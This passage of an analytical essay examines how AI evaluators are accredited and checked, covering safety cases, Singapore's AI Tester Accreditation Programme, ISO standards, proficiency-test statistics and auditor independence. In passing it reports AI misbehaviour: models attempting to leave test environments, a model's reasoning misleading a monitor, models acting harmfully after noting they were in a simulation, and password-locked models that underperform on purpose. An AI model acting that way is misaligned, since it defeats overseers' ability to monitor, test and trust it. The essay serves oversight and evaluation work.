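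Other fields deal with this by studying near misses, which are far more frequent than disasters. Anthropic did so when it raised its rating after incidents that fell well short of catastrophe. It could also predict near misses, for example by stating how many attempts to leave a test environment it expects its monitors to find in the next six months. If the monitors found several times that number, readers would have a reason to distrust Anthropic's other estimates too. Accurate predictions would be weaker evidence that those estimates are reliable, because a forecaster can be right about frequent small incidents and wrong about how one might grow into a catastrophe.

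### Safety cases

Engineers who can't test for a rare disaster often write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) proposes several types of argument for AI. A developer can argue that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that its safeguards would prevent one, or that the model can be trusted not to cause one even if it could. Anthropic's August report uses all three, and METR found the argument from incapability the most convincing.

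A laboratory report starts from a test and limits what readers may conclude from it. A safety case starts from the conclusion and works back to everything that has to be true, including things nobody has tested. This suits misalignment better, because a coverage gap appears as an assumption with little evidence next to it. Part of a case built from Anthropic's account of the incidents might look like this:

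| Assumption | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors would catch dangerous actions | New live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents | The model's reasoning misled a monitor that works after the event |
| Audits cover the situations that matter | Anthropic has added tests based on the incidents | The audits had no such tests beforehand |
| Models behave in tests as they do in use | A simulated version reproduced the harmful behaviour | Newer models acted harmfully only after stating that they were in a simulation |

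Anthropic's report comes close to this. It breaks its conclusion into numbered claims, has a section on considerations outside its scope, and lists four limitations: the models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, evaluation awareness may be more common than it seems, and some misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Placing each limitation beside the claims it could undermine would make it easier to see that the first, stronger covert capabilities, could undermine nearly all of them.

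A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the safety case left out the danger that probably destroyed the aircraft, and that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway". A structured argument only helps if someone with enough access looks for the hazards it leaves out, and METR's October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report.

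## Singapore's scheme and other plans to accredit AI evaluators

Anthropic's staff know enough about AI testing to pick a competent reviewer such as METR, but a hospital that wants its chatbot tested is less able to judge who is competent. Singapore's economic development agency says nobody has clearly defined what a qualified AI testing firm is, so businesses struggle to find a capable one (EDB, 2026).

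### The AI Tester Accreditation Programme

The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), runs Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP). A minister announced the programme on May 18, 2026, and it launched on October 14 with five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, stressed at the launch that an accredited firm can't necessarily test every type of AI system. The foundation recognises each firm for particular testing skills.

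The programme grew out of a trial scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which paired companies that use AI with testing firms. *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (Roy Choudhury, 2026) reports that the sandbox had covered 30 applications in 14 sectors by May. *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (AI Verify Foundation, 2026) lists some of them. Changi General Hospital had a firm test a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis, treatment and doses. Vulcan tested a Thai company's internal chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters, a list specific enough to show readers which languages were not tested.

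These are all applications built on language models. Being able to test a hospital chatbot doesn't show that a firm can test GPT-6.2 Astra for hacking ability, so AI TAP has little bearing so far on developers' claims about their most capable models.

Under the criteria in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the foundation compares the testing services a firm claims to offer with guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. It also checks the firm's track record, finances and capacity, and whether the firm can do the work in its declared business scope. IMDA added to these guidelines on the day of the launch by releasing a starter kit for testing AI agents. According to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026), the new kit covers the final outcome as well as the tools an agent used, the information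 it opened and whether it kept to its permissions.

The foundation warns buyers that an accredited firm's assessment covers a defined set of risks. It doesn't cover risks that emerge later, differences in how a customer deploys the system, problems that arise when the system connects to other companies' software, or changes made after the test. A buyer who reads this warning will know more about the limits of the result than most readers of a system card do.

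The criteria that the foundation published before the launch don't mention uncertainty or ISO/IEC 17025. A firm could presumably meet these criteria and still report that a hospital chatbot answered 47 of 50 questions correctly, or 94%, without adding that the 95% interval runs from 84% to 98%.

| | ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation | AI TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | An accreditation body, usually one that its foreign counterparts have checked | AI Verify Foundation |
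| Basis | The international standard for laboratories | Guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit, plus business checks |
| Scope | A published list of tests, items and methods | Specific testing skills and a documented range of risks |
| Uncertainty | The laboratory must evaluate it, and report it where it matters | Not in the published criteria |
| Duration | Varies, with checks in between | 12 months |
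| Fees | Usually | None |

The 12-month limit suits a field that changes this fast. The lack of fees helps small firms, and the foundation doesn't lose income when it turns a firm away. But the foundation also wants to build a local industry. It offers accredited firms introductions to customers and expects them to commit to doing business in Singapore. That aim may make it harder for the foundation to reject a weak firm.

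The five firms the foundation accredited in October were all among the six it had named in May as interested. AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* shows that all five had already worked as testers in the sandbox, so this overlap is not suspicious. Still, a buyer would learn a lot from knowing how many firms applied and how many failed.

### A proposed standard for the tests

Most AI tests, unlike helmet tests, have no published standard that specifies what the evaluator has to do. Singapore has proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announced in April 2026. The standard would cover benchmarking and red-teaming and is meant to make results reproducible and comparable. The proposal was on the agenda that week at a meeting of more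 than 35 national standards bodies.

If the final text required evaluators to test a chatbot in every language its owner offers, for example, a firm that tested only English would have to list the other languages as exclusions. Accreditation bodies could also cite the standard in the method column of a scope.

Benchmarking should be easier to standardize than red-teaming, since a standard can fix the number of runs, the scoring and the settings to report. If a standard listed the attacks for red-teaming, developers could train their models to resist them. It would do better to specify how much effort testers must make, what access they need and what records they must keep, much as the rating of a burglary-resistant safe specifies which tools it must resist and for how many minutes.

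Timing is a problem for both, because international standards often take about three years to go from proposal to publication, and AI models change a lot in that time. Three years before Singapore's proposal, GPT-4 had been out for about five weeks.

### Certification, inspection and testing

An AI company can truthfully advertise an accredited assessment even if nobody tested its model, because accreditation also covers work other than testing. *Testing (excluding medical examinations)*, a page from the French accreditation body Cofrac, gives a different standard for each type of work: ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17020 for inspection and ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify management systems.

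Accredited AI assurance has gone furthest with management systems. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, including its policies, responsibilities and handling of risk. A certification body audits the organisation and issues a certificate, and an accreditation body checks the certification body. UKAS has accredited BSI, the British standards organisation, to certify organisations in this way. SAC, Singapore's national accreditation body, has a similar programme, described in its *Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*. This programme is separate from AI TAP.

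A developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has convinced an auditor that it manages AI in an orderly way, but the auditor didn't measure whether the developer's model helps people hack. UKAS overstates the standard when it describes it as "ensuring that systems are safe", because a management audit can't ensure that.

Inspection examines the product more directly. An inspector compares a system or its design with a set of requirements, often using professional judgement. In June 2026, ANAB (2026) announced that it had accredited Nvidia's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab under ISO/IEC 17020. The lab inspects robots and other machines that companies build with Halos, Nvidia's safety technology. It doesn't assess chatbots. Its customers are also Nvidia's customers, so ANAB has to keep checking its impartiality.

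No laboratory seems to have announced an ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for testing language models. The nearest example is a software laboratory in Kuala Lumpur. SAMM (2026), the Malaysian accreditation scheme, granted it a scope on January 22, 2026, and several entries name AI, alongside blockchain and digital forensics. But the methods in those entries are general standards for software requirements and for reviewing documents such as designs and test plans. A laboratory can do that work without querying a language model, which a customer who saw "AI" and "ISO/IEC 17025" on the same page could easily miss.

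The absence of an announcement is weak evidence, for the same reasons as in the Salmonella example. China's accreditation body alone had accredited 21,189 laboratories, according to *我国认证认可检验检测2025年度统计数据发布* (Li, 2026), a report on the country's 2025 figures. China also has a national standard with measures and methods for evaluating large models, *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model—Part 2* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), in force since February 2025. A Chinese laboratory may well have added this standard to its scope without anyone abroad noticing.

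### Checking evaluators against one another

Accredited laboratories often compare their results in proficiency tests, whose organisers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17043. Each laboratory reports a result with its expanded uncertainty, and the organiser can compare any two results with this formula:

E = (x₁ − x₂)/√(U₁² + U₂²)

The numerator is the difference between the two results. The denominator is the expanded uncertainty of that difference, if the two laboratories' errors are independent. An E between −1 and 1 means that the laboratories agree within their stated uncertainties. In most proficiency tests, x₂ is a reference value that the organiser gets from a more accurate laboratory or from the participants' combined results.

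Suppose two evaluators test the same model on the same kind of hacking tasks. One reports a success rate of 46% ± 9 points and the other 61% ± 8.

E = (61 − 46)/√(8² + 9²) = 15/12.0 = 1.25

That is above the usual limit of 1. If both uncertainties were right, a gap this large would occur only about 1.3% of the time, so at least one of them is probably too small, but the formula can't identify which. With ten evaluators, the organiser could see whose result was far from the rest, although if nine of them shared a bad method, the tenth would look wrong.

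An evaluator can also pass by reporting a large uncertainty. If the second evaluator had reported 61 ± 30, E would have been 0.48. The organiser therefore needs a limit on U as well, like the European cap on the uncertainty for lead.

The formula needs two adjustments for AI. The first applies when evaluators share tasks. If both used the same 100 tasks, luck in the choice of tasks affected both scores equally and can't explain the gap between them, so each evaluator should leave that source of uncertainty out of U for this comparison. If the remaining uncertainties were ± 5 and ± 4, E would be 2.3, and the disagreement would look much worse.

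The other adjustment is for elicitation. An evaluator who declares 46% as a lower bound on the model's ability hasn't contradicted a colleague who got 61% with better prompts. An organiser could run two rounds to deal with this. In one, everybody uses the same prompts, tools and computing budget, and the scores should agree. In the other, everybody tries to get the highest honest score, and a low score indicates weak elicitation. Researchers have made "password-locked" models, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. The organiser would know such a model's full ability and could see how much of it each evaluator uncovered without the password.

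AI evaluators have one advantage over chemists here. Two bottles of water are never quite identical, but two copies of a model's weights are.

### Joint exercises and withheld data

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, then under an earlier name, began joint testing with a pilot in November 2024. Government institutes from the US, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, a tendency to make up statements, and performance in several languages.

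A larger group led by Singapore followed in February 2025. It tested two models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The network's account, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describes more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in five categories, such as violent crime and privacy. An AI grader and human graders both assessed the answers. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI grader's reliability also varied. The network recommended translations adapted to local culture, stricter checks of the AI grader's instructions, and clearer guidance for human graders.

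Those recommendations indicate why the institutes' results could differ even with the same model. The institutes mostly worked in their own languages, so if one reported more harmful answers in Kiswahili than another did in French, the cause could be the model, the translation or stricter graders. To tell these causes apart, an organiser could have two institutes test the same language independently, or have both groups of graders score the same answers.

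The third exercise, in 2025, was about agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. According to the network's *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, the participants concentrated on problems of method rather than on the results. That was sensible at such an early stage, but it means that the exercises, unlike a proficiency test, don't show which evaluators agree within their stated uncertainties.

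Withheld data could allow a stricter exercise. NIST has long tested face-recognition software on images that the developers have never seen, and it has a programme of AI tests on withheld data for 2026. Developers can't train on data they don't have, and NIST tests every product under the same conditions. But because NIST is the only tester, an error in its method would affect every product's score. To check evaluators as well, an organiser would have to give several of them the same withheld tasks, which would make leaks more likely.

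### Auditors by December 31

Some companies will have to choose auditors without waiting for these plans. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes bringing in outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire theirs by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

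Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a serious gap because it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then take as an endorsement of the whole system. This is a coverage gap, and she wants reports to state their scope, limits and main findings. She also points out that an expert in how models behave isn't necessarily qualified to audit a company's controls, and vice versa.

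Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Others who call for accreditation have similar interests. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reports BSI's accreditation alongside a warning about a "wild west" in AI audits. ANAB accredits organisations against recognised standards, and its director has argued that safety evaluations carry weight only if evaluators can demonstrate competence against such standards. At the foundation's event in May, April Chin of Resaro said that accreditation helps people know how an AI product "will perform in the real world". Accreditation can't show this directly, because it covers the tester rather than the product.

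These firms have something to sell, so they have little reason to argue that the tests themselves aren't ready. That doesn't make them wrong, and Desai's criticism of the accord is convincing regardless of who makes it.

### Access is not evidence

An accredited evaluator can do only as much as the developer allows. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Apollo Research (2026), itself an evaluator, argues that evaluators need deeper access, including to models' internals, because of evaluation awareness.

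More access alone won't be enough. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure the results are useful once companies give evaluators access. METR's October reviewers saw the internal version of Anthropic's risk report and still found its evidence weak. An evaluator with complete access but no validated test for hidden goals still couldn't rule them out. Reports should state both what the evaluator could see and how well its methods work, because readers may mistake a long list of permissions for a thorough test.

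Evaluators may also worry about losing access to models if they speak out, a fear raised in comments on the online essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*. They have to ask the developer for access to an unreleased model, whereas a laboratory that tests helmets can buy them in a shop.

### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays?

Laboratories' customers usually choose and pay them too. ISO/IEC 17025 relies on impartiality rules and assessors to limit the resulting bias. AI has few large developers, so losing one customer could cost an evaluator a big part of its income.

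Letting developers choose their evaluator can bias results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators use slightly different methods, and their scores for the same model differ with a standard deviation of 7 points. The lowest score will on average be about 8 points below the mean. A developer that has learned from earlier models which evaluator tends to report the lowest scores could hire that one. A model that averages 54% across the five would then score about 46% and fall below a threshold of 50%.

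The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign the auditors so that developers don't choose their own. The memo compares this with the auditing of public companies' accounts, where an independent board oversees the auditors. One reason it gives for favoring a clearinghouse over direct testing by an agency is that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' independence.

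The memo's claim that AI safety claims rely entirely on companies' own tests and on vendors they choose is overstated, since government institutes such as AISI also test models. But good evidence from another field supports its central idea. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, had others recheck some of their readings and later paid them for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the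 factories cut their pollution.

The researchers made all the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from random assignment and how much from the rechecks. AI evaluators would find the rechecks hardest to copy. An inspector can measure a chimney again the next week, but an evaluator who repeats a test for hidden goals may only repeat the first evaluator's mistake. The clearinghouse's fees are also a weak point, because if they are optional, a developer that expects a bad report can stay out unless its customers or the law require it to take part.

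*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests instead that non-profit auditors take money from companies, governments and donors, so that no single funder is indispensable. Developers would submit a model at least a week before release, and the auditor would commit to publishing the results at launch. That commitment would remove the veto that Anthropic had over METR's review. However, the developer would tell the auditor which evaluations to run, so it could avoid embarrassing ones. The one-week minimum is also short. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so four consecutive runs of that length would take more than seven days.

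### Accredit now or wait?

CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. If governments require audits before anyone has agreed on who is qualified, developers will be free to hire the cheapest or most lenient evaluator. Accreditation would at least give evaluators common duties and make their reports easier to compare. It would also provide a way to sanction them, as it did with the District of Columbia's forensic laboratory.

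The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties group, is more cautious. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools and appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers in the city and found published audits from only 18. The law leaves employers a lot of room to decide that their tools aren't covered. It requires auditors to look for differences by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age or disability, so even a fully compliant employer's audit may have gaps that job applicants don't suspect.

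The Center for Democracy and Technology's companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds the more basic objection that evaluators still find it very hard to build tests that reliably measure what they want to measure. Accrediting those tests now could make them harder to replace. Once assessors have approved a written method, a firm that finds a better one has to get the new method approved too, and its competitors have a reason to defend the old one. Buyers may also treat the accreditation mark as proof that the method works.

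Each side has a point about a different part of accreditation. An accreditation body could already require evaluators to identify the exact model they tested, list what they left out, give an uncertainty interval for percentages, name who paid and correct their mistakes openly, because none of this needs mature science. But checking an evaluator's records can't settle the scientific question of whether a test measures a model's ability to help build a biological weapon or its tendency to deceive. Assessors should therefore leave such claims out of the evaluator's accredited scope for now.

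AI TAP could move in this direction fairly soon. The first five accreditations expire in October 2027, and the foundation plans to introduce changes to its criteria through renewals. It could require firms to state uncertainty, and have all five test the same chatbot and publish their values of E.
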